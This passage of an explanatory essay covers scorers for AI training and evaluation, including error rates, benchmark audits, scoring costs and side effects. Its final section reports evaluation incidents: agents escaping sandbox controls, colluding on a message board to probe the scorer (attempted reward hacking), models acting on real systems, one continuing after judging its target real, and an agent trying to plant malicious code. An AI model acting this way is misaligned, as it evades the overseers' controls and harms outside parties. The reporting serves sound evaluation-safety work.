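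Such a test measures the false-pass rate on near-misses that researchers made, not on attempts that a model will make, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts may be harder to judge. The number of candidates also limits what the test can show. If none of n independent wrong candidates passes, we can be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 2% takes 150 wrong candidates, and showing that it is below the 0.05% of the earlier example takes about 5,500. Terminal-Bench had about four damaged candidates per task, which is enough to expose little more than a gross defect in one scorer.

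When passes are rare, it takes less work to examine the passes. Reading 50 randomly chosen passes gives a direct estimate of the share that are correct, and it doesn't require knowing p, a or b. Reading rejected attempts to find false fails is much less efficient on a hard task, because hardly any of them are good. It is better to test for false fails with several different solutions that are known to be good.

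### Preventing false fails

Many false fails come from how the task is written. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026), drawing on his work as a Terminal-Bench reviewer, calls a task verifiable if a program is "all-but-guaranteed" to detect errors and accept correct solutions. He expects that program to run hundreds of times without itself failing. He calls a task well-specified if two experts who read the description would write scorers that pass the same solutions.

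The two-expert test is meant as a rough guide, but we could carry it out literally. A second person writes a scorer from the description alone, and we run both scorers on the same candidates. Each disagreement exposes a bug in one of the scorers or an ambiguity in the description. The test can't find mistakes that both people make, such as forgetting about empty lists.

Scorers that accept only their author's approach are common, according to Bercovich, often because the author built the scorer backwards from one solution. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) he describes a task about setting file permissions so that only certain users could perform certain operations. One group of tests tried the operations as different users. Another checked the permission settings themselves, and could have rejected an arrangement that worked but looked different. Chance can also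 cause false fails. When he ran his own solution to a task about word meanings 25 times, the word that should have come first landed anywhere from 1st to 40th, so any strict cut-off would have rejected some runs of a good solution.

To test whether a scorer is too strict, he suggests temporarily adding hints to the description and naming the method. If an agent still fails with that much help, the scorer is worth checking.

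### Audits of published scorers

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. The solver gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the repair, and has to fix the problem. The scorer then runs tests that the solver can't see. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the software still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

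OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked anything they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, and almost all of these flaws lead to false fails. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they tested for things that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the problem description, so a solver who repairs the fault and calls the function something else fails.

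OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 tasks have no flaws, 82 of the 500, or 16%, do. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%.

Some models did pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. These false fails therefore penalise models that work from the description but not those that have seen the answer. This is worse than lowering the maximum achievable score, because it can change which model scores higher.

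OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on the set's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). Overly strict tests and missing requirements again caused false fails, as did some misleading descriptions. Tests that covered too little of the requested feature caused false passes, and were the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

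The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, although the engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks to be sound. Another 9.4% had lenient tests, which brings the total to 75.3%, so models must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were faulty. They may have guessed the missing details or remembered them. The verdict on a broken task is therefore unreliable, and it could be either a pass or a fail.

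FrontierMath shows that a wrong answer key can do as much damage as a bad test. It is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and a script compares each answer with a stored one. The problems have large numbers or complicated objects as answers, and Epoch AI puts the chance of guessing one at below 1%, so false passes from lucky guesses should be rare. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, 42% of the original 350. In the hardest group, the errors affected 19 of 50. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores went up "across the board" and the ranking of models stayed similar. That points to false fails, with models losing marks for correct answers. (A wrong key can also cause a false pass, but only if the solver makes the same mistake as the author.)

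In Epoch's earlier checks, mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. The final figure, which came after an AI-assisted review, was eight times higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page in May, that review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though people had not finished checking them. The earlier reviewers may have had a narrower idea of what counts as an error, but they seem to have missed most of them. OpenAI also says flaws are easier to find now that models can help with the search. An error rate estimated two years ago may therefore be much too low.

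Most of the audits described so far began with failed attempts or with the problems themselves, but METR has twice examined attempts that passed. In August 2025, METR had an agent built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, without showing it the tests. It passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was good enough for the project to accept as it stood. Of the four that had passed the tests, one had a fault in its core functionality, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked proper tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, on tasks that had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours. All 11 attempts that failed the tests had faults in their core functionality, so there was no sign of false fails.

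Four passing attempts are too few to say much about, and the reviewers didn't work on those projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study that addressed both problems. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and gave them 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

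The maintainers approved only 68% of those human changes. Human judgement has a false-fail rate too, or at least an inconsistency that looks like one, so METR divided every approval rate by 68% to adjust for it. After that adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower than they had on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed those tests. Some had poor style or ignored a project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem, and The Decoder, a news site, emphasised that many of the rejections were for these serious faults.

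METR also asked the maintainers to look at 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found a false fail on only 1 of 27 tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and the maintainers' three projects don't include the one with the `get_annotation` problem. OpenAI also selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where false fails are bound to be concentrated. Each audit mostly found the kind of error that its sample was likely to contain. SWE-bench Verified's scorer is too strict on some solutions and too lenient on others, and examining only failures or only passes would reveal just one of these problems.

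### Is correctness a fourth condition?

In the definition, "scores" has to mean that the program returns the score the candidate deserves under the task's own rule for what counts as an answer. If returning any number were enough, every task would be easy to verify, even picking the best poem in a pile, because a program that gives every candidate full marks is short, takes almost no compute to run and has no side effects. The definition therefore already requires correctness, so a fourth condition requiring it would be redundant.

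This condition still deserves its own line on any checklist because the others are much easier to check. Anyone can read a short program, time it, and see what it changes. Expert reviewers missed the errors in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and in both cases the scoring program ran exactly as written.

Correctness can't mean perfection either, or no task that relies on a sample of tests would qualify. How much error is tolerable depends on the use. A false-pass rate of 2% does little harm when comparing models that solve half of the problems, but in a search where only one attempt in 200 is right, it means that most passes are wrong. This is consistent with the earlier claim that the definition doesn't depend on how hard a task is to solve, because the error rates depend on the scorer and the kinds of attempt it receives, and difficulty only affects how likely a passing attempt is to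 be right. Anyone who calls a task easy to verify should estimate both error rates, say which candidates the estimates come from, and let readers put in their own p.

Whether a verdict is an error depends on the task. A change that fixes a bug with clumsy, undocumented code is a correct pass if the task was to fix the bug, but a false pass if the task was to write code the maintainers would accept. Good tests can make the first task easy to verify. The second has no short scorer at present, and the maintainers' 68% suggests that people don't apply its rule consistently. Replacing their judgement with written criteria or a language model could repair the task, but the replacement will have its own false-pass and false-fail rates.

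## How much may one score cost?

Better tests and more careful judges can make a scorer more accurate, but they usually raise the cost of each score. The definition sets no fixed limit on that cost, because the total depends on how many scores somebody needs.

A training run of 1,000 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, needs 1,000 × 512 × 16 = 8,192,000 scores. An evaluation of 200 tasks with 5 attempts at each needs 1,000 scores.

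| Cost of one score | Evaluation (1,000 scores) | Training (8,192,000 scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 10 seconds | 23 hours |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 15.6 years |
| $10 | $10,000 | $82 million |

The times are for a single processor. With 1,000 processors, the 15.6 years shrink to about six days, so a large company might accept a minute per score. At ten dollars per score, a task is affordable for many evaluations but for hardly any training run of this size.

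Developers can respond to expensive scores by training less. *AceGRPO* (2026) describes a run on machine-learning competitions, where checking an attempt can mean training a model from scratch. The run had 400 steps of 64 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts in total, about half a percent of the 5.3 million in DeepSeek's run. At $10 a score, scoring them all would cost $256,000.

How long scoring may take also depends on how long an attempt takes. If an attempt takes a seconds and scoring it takes s seconds, then N scored attempts take N(a + s) seconds, and a faster scorer saves only a small share of that time when a is much larger than s. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, timed 7,680 attempts by models learning to fix software bugs. An attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on which of three scorers they used. The slowest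 scorer accounted for 7.2% of the total time. If the attempts had been answers to maths questions that took 20 seconds each, the same scorer would have accounted for 90%.

A task that is quick to score can still be impractical if each attempt is slow. Bercovich once wrote a task in which an agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. The scorer looked for 12 known files on the virtual disk and compared a screenshot with pictures of the login screen, among other checks. But the installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, and the task didn't make it into the first official Terminal-Bench set because it took too long to run.

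### What a score uses up

Computing time is the easiest resource to buy, because the attempts in a training step don't depend on one another and can go to different machines. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the developers of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, trained it with 20,000 environments running in parallel. Spreading the work shortens the wait, but the total cost stays about the same. It also can't make a program like the #SAT scorer practical, because the running time doubles with every extra letter.

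Scarce equipment and expert time are harder to buy. If a score takes an hour on an instrument and only one exists, 1,000 scores take six weeks of round-the-clock use and 8,192,000 take 935 years. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate machine-learning papers, and found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. At 20 hours each, grading the team's 646 runs would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work.

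More money and equipment can't eliminate all the waiting. Each training step normally uses the model that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. If a laboratory test requires cells to grow overnight, 1,000 steps would take 1,000 nights, or 2.7 years, even if the laboratory could test all 8,192 candidates in a step at once. An evaluation could finish in one night. Wei lists "fast" (a few seconds per solution) and "scalable" (many solutions at once) as separate properties, and this test would be scalable but not fast. His example of slow verification is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

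A training system can avoid some of the waiting by updating the model with whichever scores have arrived, but this favours quick solutions. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, explain why. If the model chooses solution x with probability π(x), and running x takes time Δt, then in a period T the system collects about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

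scores for it. Suppose the model chooses two solutions equally often, and one runs in a minute while the other takes ten. The quick one then produces ten times as many scores and has ten times as much influence on training, even if the slow one is better. On one text-classification task, the model ended up using a simple statistical method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods did better. The team's remedy was to multiply each update by the running time, which cancels the Δt in the formula. This can't help with solutions that run into a time limit and never get a score.

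### Noisy scores

If a scorer gives the same candidate different scores on different occasions, one score may not be enough. Suppose two candidates really differ by 1 point, and a single measurement has a standard deviation of 3 points. If we measure each candidate n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3√(2/n). Assume that we want the 1-point gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence. Then

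$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96 \times 3}{1}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

so we need about 70 measurements of each candidate, or 140 in total. Even this is lenient, because the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. To detect the gap four times out of five, we would need about 142 measurements of each. Halving the gap quadruples all of these numbers.

Evaluations of AI agents face this problem when each run needs a lot of computing. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent gets 24 hours and one GPU (the kind of processor that does most AI computing) for each competition, and earns a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough among the human entries. One pass through all 75 competitions can take 1,800 GPU-hours.

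The best agent in 2024 won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports 70.2% for a newer agent, averaged over three passes, with a standard error of 1.18 points. A few passes are enough to show an improvement that large. But the standard error implies a standard deviation of about 2 points per pass, so distinguishing this agent from one that is 1 point better would take about 32 passes of each. At 1,800 GPU-hours per pass, that is nearly 58,000 GPU-hours per agent.

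Training tolerates more noise because random errors largely cancel over many attempts. Repeated scoring can still be worthwhile when attempts take a long time. Zeng and colleagues average several scores of the same bug fix, and in their setting another score takes less than a tenth as long as another attempt. Repetition reduces only random error, so a test suite with no test for an empty list will miss the same fault every time.

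### What real scorers cost

Comparing a final answer in mathematics with a stored one takes a small fraction of a second, and *SWE-RM* (2025) describes this kind of reward as easy to scale up. A scorer that runs a language model needs more computation. In *VerIF* (2025), language models checked during training whether outputs followed instructions. The larger checker, with 32 billion parameters, ran on eight high-end GPUs. The smaller one, with 7 billion, ran on one GPU and took 120 seconds per batch, or about a quarter of a second per attempt if a batch contains 32 prompts with 16 attempts each.

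Zeng and colleagues timed three scoring methods, including running a software project's tests, and found that they took between 41 and 180 seconds. Before any test can run, somebody has to build a container (an isolated environment with the right version of every library) and work out which tests matter and how to read their results. Automatic tools can do this for only a limited share of projects, and many private or old projects have no adequate tests. The set-up has to be done only once per project, so it hardly matters if one project supplies thousands of attempts, but it matters a lot if training needs thousands of different projects.

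For machine-learning tasks, the time needed to score a candidate depends on what counts as the candidate. In MLE-bench, the candidate is a file of predictions, which the agent may take up to 24 GPU-hours to produce, and a short program compares the predictions with the true answers. If the candidate is instead the program that trains the predictive model, the scorer has to run that program. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, measured an average of 196 seconds for one run on MLE-bench tasks. Redefining the candidate can therefore change whether the task counts as easy to verify, but it only moves time between a and s, so the total N(a + s) stays the same.

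PaperBench asks an agent to write code that reproduces the results of a machine-learning paper. Scoring an attempt starts with running the code on a fresh machine, which took 5.5 minutes on average. A language model then checks the outcome against a list of about 400 requirements. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this check cost about $66 per attempt at 2025 prices, compared with about $400 for the attempt itself. Each paper's list took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

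The table below shows what these scorers would cost at the two scales used earlier. The times are for one scorer handling the attempts in sequence, with a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Scorer | One score | 1,000 scores | 8,192,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model checking instructions | 0.23 seconds | 4 minutes | 22 days |
| Tests or a substitute, for a software repair | 41–180 seconds | 11–50 hours | 11–47 years |
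| One run of a machine-learning program | 196 seconds | 54 hours | 51 years |
| Language model grading a paper replication | $66 | $66,000 | $541 million |
| Expert grading a paper replication | 20 hours (assumed) | 10 working years | 82,000 working years |

### Making a score cheaper

The simplest saving is a time limit. Zhou and colleagues stop any program that runs for more than 90 seconds and exclude the whole attempt from training, so the model learns nothing from approaches that need longer. In an evaluation, stopping early can change the result. On MLE-bench, an agent using GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions when given 24 hours for each, and in 11.8% when given 100 hours. On a few of the PaperBench papers, Starace and colleagues compared the model o1 with people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. The model was ahead at first, but the people overtook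 it after 24 hours.

Another option is to use less data in each task. Zhou and colleagues had language models invent 848 machine-learning training tasks, most with 120 to 150 examples. Shrinking existing competitions would have broken their scorers, because the test sets are fixed and the medal thresholds come from people who used the full data. In each new task, a hidden rule determines the correct answers, and the thresholds come from running standard methods on the new data. The average run time fell from 196 seconds to 14.

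After training on these tasks, a model with 30 billion parameters won medals in six of 22 real competitions (27.3%), up from three (13.6%). With counts this small, the size of the gain is uncertain. Training didn't improve the same model's medal rate with one of the two other agent programs that the team tried on these competitions. Tiny datasets also can't reward a method that helps only with millions of examples.

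A scorer can also skip its most expensive stage. A cheaper version of PaperBench judges the code without running it, which lowers the grading cost from $66 to $10. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so the cheaper version's scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full version's. Starace and colleagues recommend the cheaper version only as a noisy first indication.

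A smaller judge can also be less accurate. Starace and colleagues compared several judges with human graders on F1, a measure on which a perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scored 0.49. GPT-4o-mini cost $8 per paper and scored 0.59, o3-mini cost $66 and scored 0.83, and o1 cost $830 but scored only 0.84. In the instruction-following work, training with the small checker instead of the large one lowered the model's score on a standard test from 84.5% to 80.0%.

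Caching means storing a score and reusing it when the same candidate appears again. It works well for maths questions, where many attempts end in the same number, but not for long programs, because two attempts are rarely identical. If the scorer is noisy, caching also keeps reusing one lucky or unlucky measurement.

### SWE-RL's similarity reward

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) replaced a software project's tests with a text comparison. (This is Yuxiang Wei, not the Wei cited earlier.) They wanted to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on real bugs, but running the code took a lot of computing resources and many projects had no environment to run it in. They had a public record of about 11 million code changes that projects had accepted, so they selected bug fixes from it and rewarded the model for writing changes that resembled the accepted ones.

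The comparison uses `SequenceMatcher`, a tool that comes with Python. It finds the longest stretch of text that two sequences share, repeats the search on either side of it, and returns

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both texts. Identical texts get 1, and texts with nothing in common get 0. An attempt in the wrong format gets −1 without any comparison.

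A single line of code shows what this reward can miss. Suppose that the accepted fix contains `if x > 0:`.

| Candidate line | Same meaning as the accepted line? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if x < 0:` | No | 0.89 |
| `if 0 < x:` | Yes | 0.56 |

The wrong line differs from the accepted one by one character, while the correct line has the same parts in a different order. So the scorer measures success at a different task, writing a change that looks like the accepted one. That task is easy to verify, and the team could score 819,200 attempts without building a container for any project. Scoring them in containers, at 41 to 180 seconds each, would have taken between one and five years of processing.

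The reward worked better than this example might suggest. Given the right files and one try, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% for the same base model trained on worked examples. Wei and colleagues also tried giving credit only for an exact match with the accepted change, but the average reward stayed near zero because a bug can be fixed in many ways. Partial credit for similar text let the model learn from fixes that didn't match exactly.

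They still ran code to get their best result, 41.0%. They generated 500 fixes for each bug and chose among them partly by running tests that the model had written. This meant running tests during evaluation instead of training, and evaluation had fewer bugs to set up.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage fixes that work but look different from the accepted one. Zeng and colleagues give an example from Matplotlib, a charting library, where a fix that passed the tests got a similarity of only 0.468 because it was organised differently. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that text similarity tends to be an unreliable guide for training when it is below 0.5, whereas a language model's judgement of similarity remains useful even for fixes that look quite different. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a text-matching reward reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning.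 The gains from SWE-RL may therefore depend on the model and the rest of the training method.

Zeng and colleagues built a scorer that explores the project's files before judging a fix, without running any code. They trained copies of the same model with different scorers and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. The model fixed 60.6% of the bugs before training, 62.4% after training with real tests, and 62.0% after training with the new scorer. It stayed at 60.6% with an existing scorer that reads the fix but not the rest of the project. The gaps are fewer than ten bugs out of 500, so chance may explain some of them. The new scorer saves the work of building containers, but it was the slowest of the three, at 180 seconds a score, and training it still required running tests on attempts at 3,700 bugs.

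## What does scoring a candidate change in the world?

Comparing a bug fix with the accepted one, as SWE-RL's scorer does, changes nothing outside the computer's memory. Running the fix is different, because the scorer then executes code that nobody has read, and that code can write files, send messages or use up something that the next attempt needs. The definition of an easy-to-verify task rules out side effects, but people who say that scoring has none can mean several things:

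- Scoring one candidate doesn't alter the score of the next.
- The test does no harm, even when everything goes as its author planned.
- The candidate does nothing beyond what the test calls for while it runs.

Whether scoring a candidate does harm is a separate question from whether it affects later scores. A scorer that fails to delete a scratch file hurts nobody but may get the next score wrong. A drug trial that uses a new volunteer for every dose keeps its scores separate but can still kill someone. A program being scored may sort a list correctly and also delete the user's photographs.

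Training needs all of these requirements to be met. An evaluation also needs scores that don't influence one another, but with a few dozen attempts, a person can restore the starting conditions by hand. An evaluation can sometimes accept a risky test too, as in a clinical trial, where doctors test a handful of candidates with consent and supervision. But evaluators can't be lenient about what a candidate does while it runs, especially when they have switched off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

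### Leftovers

Suppose the task is to write a program that adds up a column of figures and saves the total in a file. The scorer runs the candidate, opens the file and compares the number with the correct total. If the scorer doesn't delete the file after a correct candidate runs, any later candidate that writes nothing will pass, even an empty program.

Say that 5% of attempts are correct, that the rest crash before writing anything, and that the scorer handles 16 attempts in a row without cleaning up. Attempt number i passes if at least one of the first i attempts was correct, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^i. The expected number of passes is

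$$\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(1-0.95^{\,i}\right)\approx 5.4$$

so the mean score is 34% instead of 5%. Yet the scoring rule is right, and anyone who tested the scorer on one candidate at a time, from a clean start, would find no false passes at all.

Changes left behind by one attempt can also make later correct attempts fail. If 16 correct attempts to buy a lamp share a shop with only one in stock, the first succeeds and the other 15 fail. DeepSeek's formula would give the first attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. These would cancel out if all 16 attempts were identical, but if they differed, training would favour whichever ran first.

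To state the condition exactly, let w be the state of everything that can affect a score, and suppose that scoring candidate a changes w to w′. Scores are independent if

$$\mathrm{score}(b, w') = \mathrm{score}(b, w)$$

for every pair of candidates a and b. This allows a log of past scores, or a cache that makes later scores faster without altering them. The definition's ban on lasting changes is stricter, but nobody minds a log.

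The usual way to meet the condition is to save a copy of the starting state and restore it before each attempt. Undoing each action is less reliable, because the action can leave traces. If a customer cancels an order, for example, the shop still has a record of the cancellation and may treat them differently next time. Saving copies also makes it possible to run a thousand attempts at once, each on its own copy.

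### Grindability and computer use

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed the word "grindable" for tasks that a model can practise in this way. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he asks why models have improved more slowly at computer use than at coding and maths, even though it is usually obvious whether an attempt succeeded. Computer use means operating ordinary websites and applications as a person would, for example to order an item.

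Patel says it must also be possible to run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that can be reset and always responds to the same actions in the same way. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all practice the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would notice the bots and block them.

His evidence is indirect. He mentions other possible causes, such as the shortage of good training data that combines text with images and the amount of a model's working memory that video takes up, but he doesn't try to separate their effects. Still, the argument fits the scale of training. A run with 8,192,000 scored attempts would result in millions of orders, and somebody would have to pay for them and return the goods.

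Patel adds grindability as a second requirement because he calls a task "verifiable" if somebody can tell whether an attempt worked. Under the stricter definition of an easy-to-verify task, a live purchase may already fail because scoring it has side effects, depending on what counts as the candidate. If the candidate is a list of clicks, scoring it means carrying them out, which buys the lamp. If the candidate is a completed order, the scorer only has to read the shop's records, but the agent has already bought the lamp. As with the running time of machine-learning programs, redefining the candidate only changes when the problem occurs.

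Developers can build a copy of the shop to avoid using the live one. The agent places its order there, the scorer looks for the order in the copy's database, and the system then restores the database. τ²-bench, whose scorers Zhang and colleagues audited, works in a similar way. Patel thinks that copying applications such as Gmail and Slack currently takes too much labour to do on a large scale. He expects rapid progress once models can write accurate copies themselves, which would also give them useful practice at coding. Scale Labs, part of a company that builds training environments, wrote in October 2026 that the hard part is making environments realistic, accurate and scalable at once. It has a commercial interest in saying so, although it was releasing its own tools as open source at the time.

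A copy solves the resetting problem but may be inaccurate. It might accept an order that the real shop would refuse because the seller doesn't deliver to that address. A pass then shows only that the agent can use the copy. Real websites also change their layout, run out of stock and ask for a confirmation code by phone. The trained model therefore has to make some real purchases to test how well the skill carries over, but an evaluation needs only a few.

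Programmers can copy the shop's website because it is already a program. Nobody has a program that behaves like an electorate, a jury or the customers of a new business. Patel gives winning an election, winning a court case and building a company as examples of skills that a model can't practise inside a data centre. The result may take months or years, and nobody can replay the campaign a thousand times with one decision changed to find out which decision mattered. So website copies can probably teach a model to fill in forms and click through a checkout, but they can't teach it which product will sell.

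### Filters for unsafe and unrepeatable programs

If scoring means running programs, the scorer can refuse the ones that would be dangerous or hard to repeat. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, needed such a filter because their model wrote its own training tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. Before a proposed program and input become a task, they go through these checks:

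1. Run the program on the input. It must return something without an error, and what it returns becomes the stored answer.
2. Look for packages on a banned list, such as `sys` and `shutil`, that might harm the Python environment. (The model gets the list in its instructions.)
3. Run the program again from the start. If the two outputs differ, reject it.

A proposal that fails counts as badly formatted and earns the model −1.

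The repeatability check screens out programs whose output can change between runs. If a program rolls a die and the stored answer is 2, a solver that predicts 4 hasn't made a mistake, so comparing its prediction with the stored answer can't score it fairly. Zhao and colleagues excluded random programs to keep the scorer simple, though they consider them important and would like to include them in later versions. Even with this restriction, training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on maths and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4.

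They used only two runs to save computation, but two runs miss many programs whose output varies. If a program gives an unusual output with probability q and otherwise always gives the same one, both runs agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A program whose output depends on a fair coin toss passes half the time. One that gives an unusual output in 1% of runs passes 98% of the time, and catching it with 95% probability would take 299 runs. Repetition also can't catch a program that returns today's date, since both runs happen on the same day.

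The paper lists the first run before the search for banned packages. Searching first is safer, because a harmful program can do its damage the first time it runs. A list of banned packages is also a weak defence on its own, since Python's built-in `open` function can overwrite a file without any import. Zhao and colleagues describe these checks for proposed programs, but in one task type the solver also writes programs that the scorer has to run. The filter reduces accidents, but the programs still need a sandbox, an isolated environment that the scorer can discard afterwards.

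### Tests that do harm

Even a perfect reset doesn't help if the test itself hurts people. The drug dose is one example, and a change to the settings of a live power grid is another. A short program can check from the instrument readings whether the voltage stayed within limits, but a bad candidate can black out a hospital. The same problem arises with a campaign message sent to real voters. A program can count the donations that follow, but the voters will have already read the message, even if it scores badly.

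If one candidate in 1,000 does serious harm, an evaluation with 1,000 attempts causes one such case on average, and a training run with 8,192,000 attempts causes about 8,000. That number doesn't always fall as the candidates improve. A better dose is usually safer, but the message that raises the most money may do so by misleading people, in which case the harm grows with the score.

METR avoided physical tests when it asked the public for evaluation tasks. Somebody offered problems in chemical engineering and materials science, such as modelling a reactor or designing a new alloy. METR replied that these would probably be acceptable if the solver could work entirely on a computer and somebody could check the solution without a physical experiment. A reactor model can meet that requirement because a program can compare its predictions with existing measurements. An alloy that nobody has made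 is harder to check, unless a simulation can reliably predict its properties.

This rule excludes even tests that endanger hardly anyone, such as melting a small sample of metal. It also excludes tests that are slow, expensive or hard to repeat identically.

### When the candidate acts

An agent's attempt is a series of actions, so scoring it often requires letting the agent act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an evaluation of how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another, and used an improvised message board to share what they found. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.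 Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*). The attack was an attempt at reward hacking, but it didn't raise the agents' scores. OpenAI explains that many agents already had the answer and were worried about an extra condition in the published version of the scorer, which OpenAI's own version didn't check.

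Isolation therefore has to withstand a candidate that is looking for a way out and may also look for information about the scorer. Isolation between attempts matters too. Supposedly separate runs influenced one another through a service that many sandboxes shared, so a single score no longer measured what one agent could do alone.

Isolation can also fail without anyone responding. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report on 44 incidents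 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that in six of those runs a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three outside organisations in total. The models did this without breaking through any barrier, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that there was no connection, so they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In one evaluation, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website.

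Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't isolate it. Here the false statement probably made matters worse by giving the models a reason to dismiss signs that their targets were real. One model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped, but another reached the same conclusion and carried on. Somebody should have tested the connection from inside the machines before the evaluation began, one of the precautions that Anthropic says could have prevented the incidents.

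Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluation with 1,000 attempts would probably include no intrusions, while a training run with 8,192,000 would include about 350. The rate could be far higher or lower for other tasks and models, but a small evaluation that goes smoothly is weak evidence that a scorer is safe to use in training.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It ran one evaluation 122 times with seven models in late July, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI counted 19 actions against real targets outside the test, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case,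 an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI says the most serious attempts failed, though some of the actions had limited real-world effects.

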